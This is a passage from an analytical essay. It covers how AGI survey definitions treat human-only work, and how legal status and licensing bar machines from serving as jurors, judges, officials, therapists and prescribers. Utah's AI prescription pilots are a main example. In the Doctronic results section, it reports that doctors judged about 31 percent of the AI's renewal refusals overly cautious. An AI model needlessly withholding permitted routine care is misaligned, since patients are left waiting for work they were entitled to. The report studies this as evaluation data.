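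The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses a definition that prevents this. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of its useful non-physical tasks. Under this definition, machines in the imaginary economy could fail at no more than two of the 20 tasks in any one job.

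The published definition has no clause about human-only work. The restriction to non-physical occupations removes athletes, surgeons and most care workers, and the 10 percent allowance may cover some of the others. Machines can skip one or two of a judge's 20 tasks if those need legal authority, but if three do, that single occupation could block the milestone, because the definition still includes the word "every". Panelists could avoid this by judging the quality of the machine's rulings and ignoring whether they were binding, but the definition contains no instruction to do so.

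LEAP also differs from ESPAI on cost and availability. AGI as LEAP defines it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labor, so it could arrive while people were still cheaper. It must also be commercially available, which excludes a system that a laboratory keeps to itself. Panelists estimate when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. This lets informed people settle borderline cases when they arise, but the date then depends partly on how quickly experts change their minds.

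The LEAP dates need some care for the same reason. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that the panel will agree before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. That does not mean even odds by 2050. Multiplying the two gives about

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or a 40 percent chance. To reach 50 percent overall, the conditional probability has to rise to 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5 percent. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50 percent in 2050 and 75 percent in 2065, so even odds fall somewhere between those years. The result is rough, because it combines medians that may come from different people.

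The survey question in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) did not mention jobs that only a human can hold, such as juror. Those jobs could not delay its milestone, because a machine had to match a typical human in only "most" professions. For the same reason, the milestone could be reached while machines still fell short in many ordinary professions. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have specified whether "most" referred to professions or to the professions that most working people do. The two could differ considerably, since a machine that could drive, clean, cook and serve in shops might cover a great many workers but only a small fraction of professions.

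One expert also wrote back that they did not know what a typical human was. The complaint is fair, because a typical human cannot perform an appendectomy, so a machine that also could not perform one would match a typical human at surgery. The definition presumably means a typical member of the profession, as the 2019 survey's wording makes clear.

| Definition | How much work | Which humans | Human-only work | Cost |
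|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, HLMI | Every task | "Human workers" | Ignore aspects | Below human cost |
| ESPAI, FAOL | Every occupation | "Human workers" | Ignore aspects, but the restatement omits this | Below human cost |
| Zhang and colleagues | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Median person paid for the task | Ignore whole tasks | No condition |
| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | Typical human | No instruction | No condition |
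| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | No instruction | Up to five times human cost |

AI companies have their own definitions. OpenAI's refers to "most economically valuable work", which weighs jobs by their value instead of counting them, so jury service, which pays very little, would hardly count. This makes the milestone more relevant to the economy, but it doesn't specify which work machines still cannot do, and "most" is as vague here as it is for professions.

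Instead of listing jobs, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed the principle that people should judge an AI system by its potential, not its deployment. This is close to ESPAI's instruction about feasibility. It works well for surgeons, because a machine could demonstrate a surgeon's skill on a simulator without a licence. It is less helpful for jurors, because a machine can show in a laboratory that it weighs evidence well, but not that it has the potential to be someone's peer.

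### Whether the wording affects the dates

Grace and colleagues expected less demanding definitions to produce earlier dates, other things being equal, but the results are mixed. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave even odds by 2040, well before the comparable date of 2057 in the 2016 ESPAI. But when Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, put the same question about most professions to AI and robotics researchers, their medians were 2061 and 2065. The paper on the first ESPAI calls Walsh's question "almost identical" to its own, although Walsh asked about most professions and the ESPAI asked about every task.

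The 2019 survey gives similar evidence. Its new respondents gave a 50 percent chance of reaching their milestone by 2060, even though it required only about 90 percent of tasks and had no cost condition. Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to the 2016 ESPAI answers and got 2058. The surveys reached different people in different years, so they cannot isolate the effect of the wording. Still, they give little sign that researchers adjust their dates for the difference between "most" and "every", and a respondent who overlooks that difference probably hasn't thought hard about the words "aspects" and "intrinsically".

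This limits how much a better clause could achieve. A complete version would tell respondents to ignore legal eligibility, official status and customers' preference for humans, to count everything else, and to drop any job in which nothing else remained. That would take up most of a paragraph, and *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, by a former AI Impacts employee, considers a fuller definition of "task" and predicts that most people would not read it carefully. It might be simpler to ask directly about what is left, for example when a machine will be able to sit through a trial and reach a sounder verdict than a jury, assuming nobody has to act on the verdict.

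## Jurors, judges and elected officials

Jurors, judges and elected officials all need a legal status before their decisions bind anyone. Few of the rules for who qualifies mention being human, and many have little to do with ability.

### Who may hold the office

In US federal courts, a juror must be a citizen who is at least 18 and has lived in the court's district for a year. The juror must also read, write, speak and understand English, be mentally and physically fit to serve, and have no pending felony charge. People with felony convictions can serve only if they have regained their civil rights. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Qualifications, Excuses, and Exemptions* lists these requirements, which come from section 1865 of title 28 of the United States Code.

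Only the conditions about English and fitness concern ability, and they are not demanding. The statutory text in FindLaw's *Qualifications for jury service* requires only enough written English to fill in the juror qualification form, which any current chatbot could do. A chatbot is ineligible because it is not a citizen. The same rule excludes a French barrister who has lived in Florida for twenty years without becoming a citizen.

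Congress could rewrite section 1865 by ordinary legislation. It widened eligibility in 1957 by opening federal juries to women, even in states that barred them from state juries. But the Sixth Amendment guarantees criminal defendants "an impartial jury". In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the Supreme Court said the essential feature of a jury is the common sense of a group of laypeople and the community's participation in deciding guilt. A defendant convicted by a machine jury could argue that no such group had heard the case, so a new statute might not be enough.

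The Constitution itself sets the qualifications for members of Congress. A representative must be at least 25, a citizen for seven years and an inhabitant of the state when elected. A senator must be at least 30 and a citizen for nine years. None of these qualifications concerns ability. The Supreme Court has held that neither Congress nor the states may add others. Removing one would take a constitutional amendment, which three-quarters of the states must ratify.

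The Constitution lists no qualifications for federal judges, not even citizenship or a law degree. A president who nominated a machine would break no explicit rule, but the text plainly implies that judges are people, since they serve "during good Behaviour" and receive a salary.

European Union law comes closer to requiring a human judge. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The same applies to systems intended for use in arbitration and similar procedures whose outcomes have legal effects. Developers must, among other things, design these systems to keep records and allow human oversight. Software that only anonymises judgments or handles office work is not included.

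The Act's preamble adds that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that a human must make the final decision. But the Act's list of banned practices does not include AI judges, and a preamble guides interpretation without creating legal duties. Each country's own law on who may be a judge is a stronger barrier.

### Judges who could be defendants

People often defend human judgment by saying that humans catch mistakes that machines miss. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) look for a reason that would hold even if machines caught those mistakes too. They propose that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should themselves be subject to the effects of such decisions, a principle they call role-reversibility.

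A juror in a burglary trial is subject to the same burglary law as the defendant and could one day be charged under it, rightly or wrongly. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this gives judging a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes the verdict a form of self-rule. They consider this one of the best reasons to keep juries, though they do not claim it is why juries began. The argument applies even if a machine would reach the same verdict on the same evidence, because the machine could not end up in the defendant's position.

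The argument requires that whoever judges could also be on trial, which presumably means having something to lose, but it does not strictly require a human. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that the legal system will be ready for robo-jurors when it has robo-defendants. If machines could one day stand trial and face penalties that mattered to them, they might qualify to judge.

Human judges also meet the ideal imperfectly. A seventy-year-old judge who sentences teenagers will never be tried in juvenile court, and a citizen who rules on a deportation runs almost no risk of being deported. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that such judges are still subject to the law in general. That seems fair, but then the ideal requires only that judges and the people they judge are both broadly vulnerable to the law, not that they could literally trade places.

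*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) questions whether machines need to be vulnerable at all. On this view, role-reversibility serves other goals, which AI judges might achieve without it. For example, role-reversibility may discourage human judges from being careless with powers that could later harm them or their families. If tests showed that a machine was careful without this incentive, role-reversibility could be necessary for human judges but not for AI ones.

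The disagreement is about whether role-reversibility is a safeguard, which better machines can replace, or part of what makes a judgment democratic. In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) insist that their argument rests on duty and holds even if machines become demonstrably superior in every practical respect. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

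A machine could reduce a sentence from four years to two, but according to the argument from mercy, it could not do so out of mercy, because it could never have been in the offender's place. The offender gets out two years early either way, and may not care why. Even if mercy does need a human, a legal system could let machines decide cases and leave mercy to people with the power to pardon, which US governors often have now. The argument therefore supports keeping some humans in the system, but not necessarily as judges.

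### Members of the community

Role-reversibility cannot explain all of the existing rules. A noncitizen who has lived in Ohio for thirty years must obey its laws and can be tried for breaking them, but cannot serve on a federal jury or in Congress, because the law also requires membership of the political community. One reason for this requirement is that juries and legislatures act in the community's name, and its members have more reason to accept a decision as their own if some of them made it.

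A machine might predict very accurately what a community would decide, just as an opinion poll taken the day before an election may predict the winner. But a poll does not put anyone in office. Similarly, a machine that always voted as a district's residents would have voted would not be their representative, although its votes would be informative about them.

Legislatures decide who can be a citizen, so this requirement could change. But past reforms, such as opening juries to women, admitted people who already lived under the law and could claim an equal say in it. They did not rest on new evidence that women weighed testimony better than men. Any argument for making machines citizens would probably have to show that they are owed that status, which a high score on a test of legal reasoning would not do.

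A related worry, raised by a philosopher in a Channels TV report, is that a governing machine would prevent deliberation by offering the "right" answer. Whether it does depends on how people use it. A council could ask the machine for the best case for each of three budgets and then debate them for a week. The worry is more serious if councillors come to think that disagreeing with the machine is irrational, which could happen even while humans hold every seat.

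### A right to a human decision, or to a better one

Some legal systems give people a right to have a human make decisions about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, some contracts and decisions authorised by another law. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) says American law is moving in the same direction, especially in criminal justice.

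In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq examines the possible justifications for such a right and finds each one inadequate, as The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* explains. He proposes instead a right to a better decision, whether from a human or a machine. Under his proposal, someone refused a benefit by a careless official would have grounds for complaint, while someone refused by an accurate machine might not.

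Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also considers the reasons for Article 22, from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all counts. His remedy, which differs from Huq's, is for the law to foster human agency by means beyond a human in the loop. The word "solely" in Article 22 helps explain the dissatisfaction, since an employer or a ministry may try to satisfy the rule by having a person approve whatever the machine produces.

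*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) makes the most direct argument for machine judges. Volokh argues that we should in principle accept software as a judge if it regularly wins opinion-writing competitions against human judges and is secure against hacking and similar attacks, even though its opinions do not come from human judgment. According to Axios' *Can judging be automated?*, a panel of humans would compare the opinions. The article also reports the objection that how a machine decides matters as well as what it decides.

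Volokh's test suits appeal judges best, because their main product is a written opinion that other lawyers can examine. It is harder to apply to a jury, which usually gives a verdict without reasons. Persuasiveness is also an imperfect measure, since a fluent opinion that misstates the evidence may persuade a panel that does not notice the error. The panel would need the full record and enough time to read it.

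Trial judges also do work that an opinion-writing contest would not test. The Akron Legal News reports that Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "machines cannot fully replace key actors in court". One of his examples was judging whether a defendant's words at sentencing are sincere, which may depend on a shaking hand or a change of tone. This is a claim about how well machines can perform, and researchers could test it by giving a machine video of the hearing. They might also find that a shaking hand is a poor guide to sincerity for human judges as well as machines.

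Even if a machine won Volokh's contest outright, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could accept that it writes better opinions and still object to it as a judge. Volokh's argument is most convincing where both sides mainly want someone to apply a rule correctly, as in a dispute over a late delivery of bricks. It is less convincing for criminal punishment, where many people also care about who does the punishing.

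Public opinion may favor humans for now. Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* mentions research suggesting that people see human judges as fairer than AI ones. Most people have never had an AI judge, though, so their answers may reflect doubts about quality that would fade with experience. According to The Regulatory Review, the public may in time stop preferring human decisions and demand AI ones.

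### Attempts so far

On 24 October 2025, the University of North Carolina (UNC) School of Law held a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. The defendant, Henry Justus, was a fictional 17-year-old Black student accused of robbery. Above the Law reports that the trial took place under an invented "AI Criminal Justice Act of 2035", with the law professor Joseph Kennedy as judge. A librarian transcribed the testimony and arguments in real time and passed them to the three systems, which then deliberated together, according to UNC Hussman School of Journalism and Media's *UNC Law holds mock AI jury*.

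The machines unanimously acquitted Justus. Kennedy had based the case on a real one in which he defended a juvenile. The judge in that case quickly convicted the juvenile, and an appeals court upheld the decision, according to the UNC School of Law. The different outcomes do not show that the machines were right. This was a single fictionalized case, the comparison is with a judge rather than a jury, and the machines worked from a transcript, so they did not see the witnesses.

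One advantage of a machine jury is that researchers can run the same trial again. They could change only the defendant's race and see whether the verdict changed, which is impossible with twelve people who have already heard the case. UNC-Chapel Hill's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025) reports that Andy Hessick, UNC's interim dean, introduced the trial by saying that jurors have biases and stop paying attention because they are human. Repeated trials could show whether machines have biases of their own. The verdict on Justus had no legal effect, so nobody bore legal responsibility for it.

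AI could more realistically decide arbitrations, because the parties choose a private decision-maker by contract and citizenship rules do not apply. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), an AI arbitrator became available in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The AI summarises the case, the parties check and comment on the summary, and a human arbitrator then validates the AI's proposed outcome and certifies the final result.

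The association claims savings of at least 20 to 25 percent in time and 35 to 45 percent in cost over ordinary documents-only arbitration. But the tool had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The article also reports plans to extend the tool to other kinds of dispute later in 2026.

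The human arbitrator is legally responsible for the award, which may have no legal force without one. US courts enforce awards under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, but the law professor Amy Schmitz says in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* that it is questionable whether they would enforce one that no human had signed. Two companies that wanted a machine to decide their dispute might therefore still pay a person to sign the award.

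Even when a person must issue the decision, AI may do much of the work. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to recommend rulings on contested unemployment benefits, based on hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would review each recommendation and, if satisfied, sign and issue the decision. The aim was to cut the ruling process from three hours to five minutes. A referee who disagreed would revise the document, and the state agency would then investigate the discrepancy.

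The referee would remain legally responsible, but five minutes is little time to check a contested case, and the prospect of an investigation could make signing the easier choice. If the number of cases stayed the same, this part of the work would take one thirty-sixth as many hours.

Albania appeared to go further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a chatbot from the government's online services portal, as a minister who would help end corruption in public contracts. Fortune (2025) reports that the avatar gave a speech to parliament arguing that the constitution mentions institutions that serve the people, not flesh or blood. But the president's decree naming the 16-member cabinet did not list Diella, according to the German broadcaster DW. Instead, a decree made Rama responsible for the virtual minister's creation and functioning.

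Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (Epoka e Re, 2026) reports that the court dismissed their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. The court held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. It also found that it could not review Diella's eligibility because, despite the wording of the decrees, there was no constitutional official to review.

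The court published its full reasons on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), they describe Diella as a program for processing data in public procurement, not a natural person with legal capacity, so the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to it. The opposition lost the case largely because the court agreed that Albania does not have a machine minister. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

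Rama therefore holds the legal responsibility. Political responsibility may be less clear. The Loop's *Albania’s AI minister* argues that the avatar lets human politicians escape blame for decisions about public contracts. Diella has probably not decided much, however. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that it is technically still a chatbot, and quotes an IT expert who sees no public evidence that it makes decisions autonomously. In September 2026, a year after the announcement, the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, with human officials as the suspects, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

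The best-known AI candidates for office have also depended on a human. In 2024, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised that a chatbot called VIC would make the decisions. The state's top election official objected that only a qualified voter could be a candidate. Miller was the legal candidate, and he lost with 327 votes. In the British general election that year, the businessman Steve Endacott ran in Brighton as the human behind "AI Steve", an avatar that discussed policy with voters, and received 179 votes. Either man, if elected, would have held the office himself and could have ignored the AI.

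### What is left when the office is set aside

Much of a judge's work, like a juror's, doesn't depend on holding the office. Judges look up precedents, notice contradictions in testimony, calculate damages and explain their reasoning. Researchers could give the same case files to judges and machines and have experienced lawyers grade the results without knowing which came from machines. To compare findings of fact, researchers could use old trials in which DNA evidence later showed who committed the crime, as long as the outcomes were not in the machines' training data.

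Other duties depend on holding the office. A machine can write a flawless order telling a factory to stop polluting a river, but the factory can ignore it unless a court issues it. Sentencing an offender or jailing a witness for contempt also requires a court's authority. A judge keeps order at a hearing partly through tact and partly because everyone in the room knows the judge can jail people.

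Elected officials' work includes tasks that machines could do, such as drafting bills, estimating how much a tax would raise and finding out why a constituent's pension has not arrived. Other tasks, such as voting on bills, appointing a police chief and resigning over a scandal, belong to the office itself. In many legislatures, unelected staff already do much of the first kind of work. Their jobs are separate occupations that don't involve acting as a citizen or voter, and machines could take them over without replacing any elected member.

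It is harder to say whether choosing between priorities needs a human. Suppose a town council can afford to keep either a library or a bus route. A machine may forecast more accurately than the councillors how many people would use each, but no later result will prove that the library was the right choice. Residents who disagree may accept the decision because they elected the councillors and can vote them out. Most towns elect a council partly because residents have never agreed on questions such as how much a library visit is worth compared with a bus journey. If they did agree, the rest of the decision would be arithmetic and forecasting, and a machine could be better at both.

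## Doctors, therapists and other licensed professionals

A doctor, unlike a judge or a councillor, holds no public office. The main legal barrier to a machine doctor is the licence.

### How a licence reserves work

A licensing statute usually defines a practice, such as diagnosing illness or prescribing drugs, and makes it unlawful for anyone without a licence. Illinois's 2025 law on AI in therapy, *Public Act 104-0054*, follows this pattern. It lets only a licensed professional provide therapy, and defines such a professional as "an individual who holds a valid license". Software is not an individual, so it cannot qualify. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

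A licence also makes its holder accountable. A licensing board can suspend or revoke it, and an injured client can sue for malpractice, which generally requires proving that the care fell below what a competent practitioner would have given. An AI model has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages, so if it harms someone, any legal liability has to fall on the company behind it or a person who relied on it.

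Lawmakers often change what a licence allows. Utah has extended prescribing authority to nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants, according to a proposal from the health technology company Doctronic in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Zach Boyd, who directs that office, acknowledges in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that doctors regard these limits as "kind of sacred", but he describes his department as "the entity that draws and redraws those lines all the time".

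### Doing the work, approving it and being liable for it

A law may require a human to do the work, to approve it, or to be someone clients can sue if it goes wrong. These requirements preserve very different amounts of human work.

Suppose a clinic handles 600 prescription renewals a week and a doctor spends five minutes on each, or 50 hours in total. If the law requires a doctor to do the work, it still takes 50 hours of a doctor's time. If software may do the work but a doctor must approve every renewal, and each approval takes 30 seconds, the doctor spends five hours. If the law requires only a doctor's name on the prescription, so that patients have someone to sue, the doctor may spend no time on renewals.

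Illinois combines these requirements. A therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or engage in any form of "therapeutic communication" with clients, which includes offering reassurance or empathy, so a human has to do those parts of the job. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. AI may also handle scheduling, billing and client records, but the therapist remains fully responsible and needs the client's written consent if the AI support involves recording or transcribing the session. Since a therapist spends much of the day talking with clients, most of the job still needs a human.

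The law took effect on 1 August 2025, when the bill became a public act (Illinois General Assembly, *HB1806*, 2025). It exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. The last exemption may allow a general chatbot that people confide in, as long as nobody offers it as a therapist. That year, Utah instead required mental health chatbots to disclose what they are and limited their use of personal information, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

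Health insurers may refuse to pay for a treatment that isn't medically necessary. Under California's SB 1120, only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional may decide whether it is, according to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024). The law took effect on 1 January 2025 and also applies to managed care plans in Medi-Cal, the state's programme for people on low incomes, provided this does not jeopardise federal funding, according to Proskauer. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) summarises an older law that already gave licensed professionals this role, so the new rules mainly stop software from taking it over.

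An insurer can still use software to read the records and recommend a decision, so the doctor's remaining work depends on how long they spend reviewing each case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used an automated system to reject over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the system. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request is putting their name to a rejection without reading the patient's file.

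Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts solely automated decisions in every occupation, from lending to medicine. When a company relies on the exception for contracts or explicit consent, the person affected can still demand human intervention, put their own case and contest the result. Decisions that use health data face stricter conditions and normally need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

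Under European regulators' guidance on Article 22, a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture is not enough. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even though the lender formally decides. Software's ranking of patients might also count as an automated decision if a hospital almost always followed it. But Article 22 does not require the human to be a doctor or to do the original work. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the article, partly by making clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it.

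### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah, by contrast, has gone furthest in relaxing its rules to allow AI. A 2024 law lets the state's AI office and the relevant industry's regulator jointly and temporarily suspend particular state rules for an individual company. Doctronic signed an agreement under this law in October 2025, and its AI began handling prescription renewals in January 2026.

A patient proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against a national database, and the patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, the system recommends renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point. The original list had about 190 common drugs and no controlled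 substances. The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose.

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors check every decision after it is made. From then on, they check between 5 and 10 percent of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first phase by requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance. It also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide.

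Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. Overall, at least one doctor approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals. The AI declined to renew the other 28 percent, and doctors thought 31 percent of those refusals were overly cautious.

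Out of 100 requests, both doctors withheld approval from about two that the AI would have renewed, while the AI needlessly held back about nine. Needless delays were more common, but one bad renewal can do more harm than several delays. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so the state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit, and the office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

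The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe without a doctor's approval. Agreement rates are also a poor way to find out whether a machine is better than doctors, because correcting a doctor's mistake would count as a disagreement. Patient outcomes would be better evidence, such as how many patients went to hospital because of a drug interaction.

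In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the AI had to make the kind of assessment the board described. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Its agreement ran until October 2026, and the state would have to make a new decision to continue it after that.

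Utah later approved an AI system that can start treatment. From September 2026, Nolla Health's system can give adults with mild or moderate acne a first prescription for a cream or gel from a pre-approved list. Doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions daily after they are issued for the next 500, and then check a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes two other pilots, approved at about the same time, that could also eventually let AI provide medication or care plans without human review.

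Even in the later phases, a licensed doctor's name goes on every prescription, but that doctor may have little to do. In Doctronic's agreement, the state promises not to discipline a doctor who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. The AI office says in its published answers that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that promise.

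The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and companies in the programme must carry malpractice insurance or be able to cover claims themselves. Normally the doctor who signs is responsible, but the law professor Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility.

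| Rule | What a human must do | What AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | Talk with clients, make decisions, approve treatment plans | Draft plans, keep records, arrange appointments |
| California SB 1120 | Decide whether care is medically necessary | Gather records and recommend a decision |
| GDPR Article 22 | Take a real part in serious decisions, or review them on request under some exceptions | Recommend, or decide alone where an exception applies |
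| Doctronic pilot, first phase | Approve each renewal in advance | Question patients and recommend renewals |
| Doctronic pilot, third phase | Check a sample and be the named prescriber | Issue routine renewals |

### The federal obstacle

A state can suspend its own rules but not federal law. Both state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That lets the pilot continue but does not settle whether it complies with federal law.

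Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" for many drugs, and H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow an AI system to count as one. The system could prescribe a drug only if the FDA had first approved, cleared or authorised the system and a state had authorised it by statute to prescribe that drug. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have also introduced bills to license AI medical services.

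### Whom licensing protects

The usual argument for licensing is that clients cannot judge the work. A patient may not discover that a doctor is incompetent until the damage is permanent, so the state checks competence in advance. Some of the best historical evidence comes from the licensing of midwives. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared American states and cities that introduced midwife licensing at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by 6 to 7 percent.

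More recent evidence suggests that a doctor's longer training can matter too. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) studied emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where nurse practitioners can treat patients without a doctor's supervision. Patients assigned by chance to a nurse practitioner rather than a doctor stayed longer and had more preventable hospital admissions in the following month.

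The argument against licensing is that it also protects existing licence holders by limiting how many others can compete with them, which raises prices. A 2015 White House report, *Occupational Licensing*, found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of the 12 studies it reviewed, but with higher prices in nine of 11. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) examined state rules on whether nurse practitioners need a doctor's supervision. Stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3 to 16 percent, with no sign of an effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. This is particularly relevant to AI because the rules concerned a doctor's supervision of someone else's work.

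Professional interests also appear in the new AI laws. The Illinois regulator, IDFPR, announced in *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) that the therapy law would protect patients "while also protecting the jobs" of qualified providers. The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 doctors, sponsored SB 1120, according to the California State Senate. All eleven members of the Utah board who asked for the suspension are doctors or physician assistants. But Doctronic also has a financial interest, and neither side's motives are evidence of whether unsupervised renewals are safe.

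Both arguments are probably right about some licences. It is much easier to see how a licence protects a surgeon's patients than a florist's customers, though Louisiana has long licensed florists. But the studies all compare people with other people, and the argument that licences protect the public changes once machines are reliably better. A law that kept patients from using safer machines would then harm the people it was supposed to protect, and only licence holders would clearly gain. Supporters of licensing could instead ask that machines pass tests as demanding as a doctor's. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts quoted by ABC News take roughly this view. They do not oppose AI prescribing, but want it to meet standards comparable to those for human doctors.

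### What a signature adds

A doctor who approves a machine's decisions can catch its errors but can also introduce new ones. Let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the doctor corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions that the doctor wrongly changes. After review, the error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*,

so review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*.

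Suppose the doctor corrects half of the machine's errors and spoils one correct decision in a hundred. If the machine is wrong 10 percent of the time, review lowers the error rate to 5.9 percent. If the machine is wrong only 0.5 percent of the time, the same doctor raises the error rate to about 1.2 percent, because the machine makes so few errors that the doctor adds more than they correct.

Experiments point to the same conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 studies and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI to begin with, and to hurt when the AI was better. In the Doctronic data, the first doctor queried about nine of every 100 recommended renewals, and the second doctor thought about six of those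 queries were unnecessary. A query usually only delays the patient's renewal, but these figures suggest that doctors sometimes intervene when they don't need to.

Checking a sample has a stronger justification. A careless doctor harms only their own patients, but a flaw in a widely used system can affect thousands of people before anyone notices. If a flaw affects one renewal in a hundred, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one case, since

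1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

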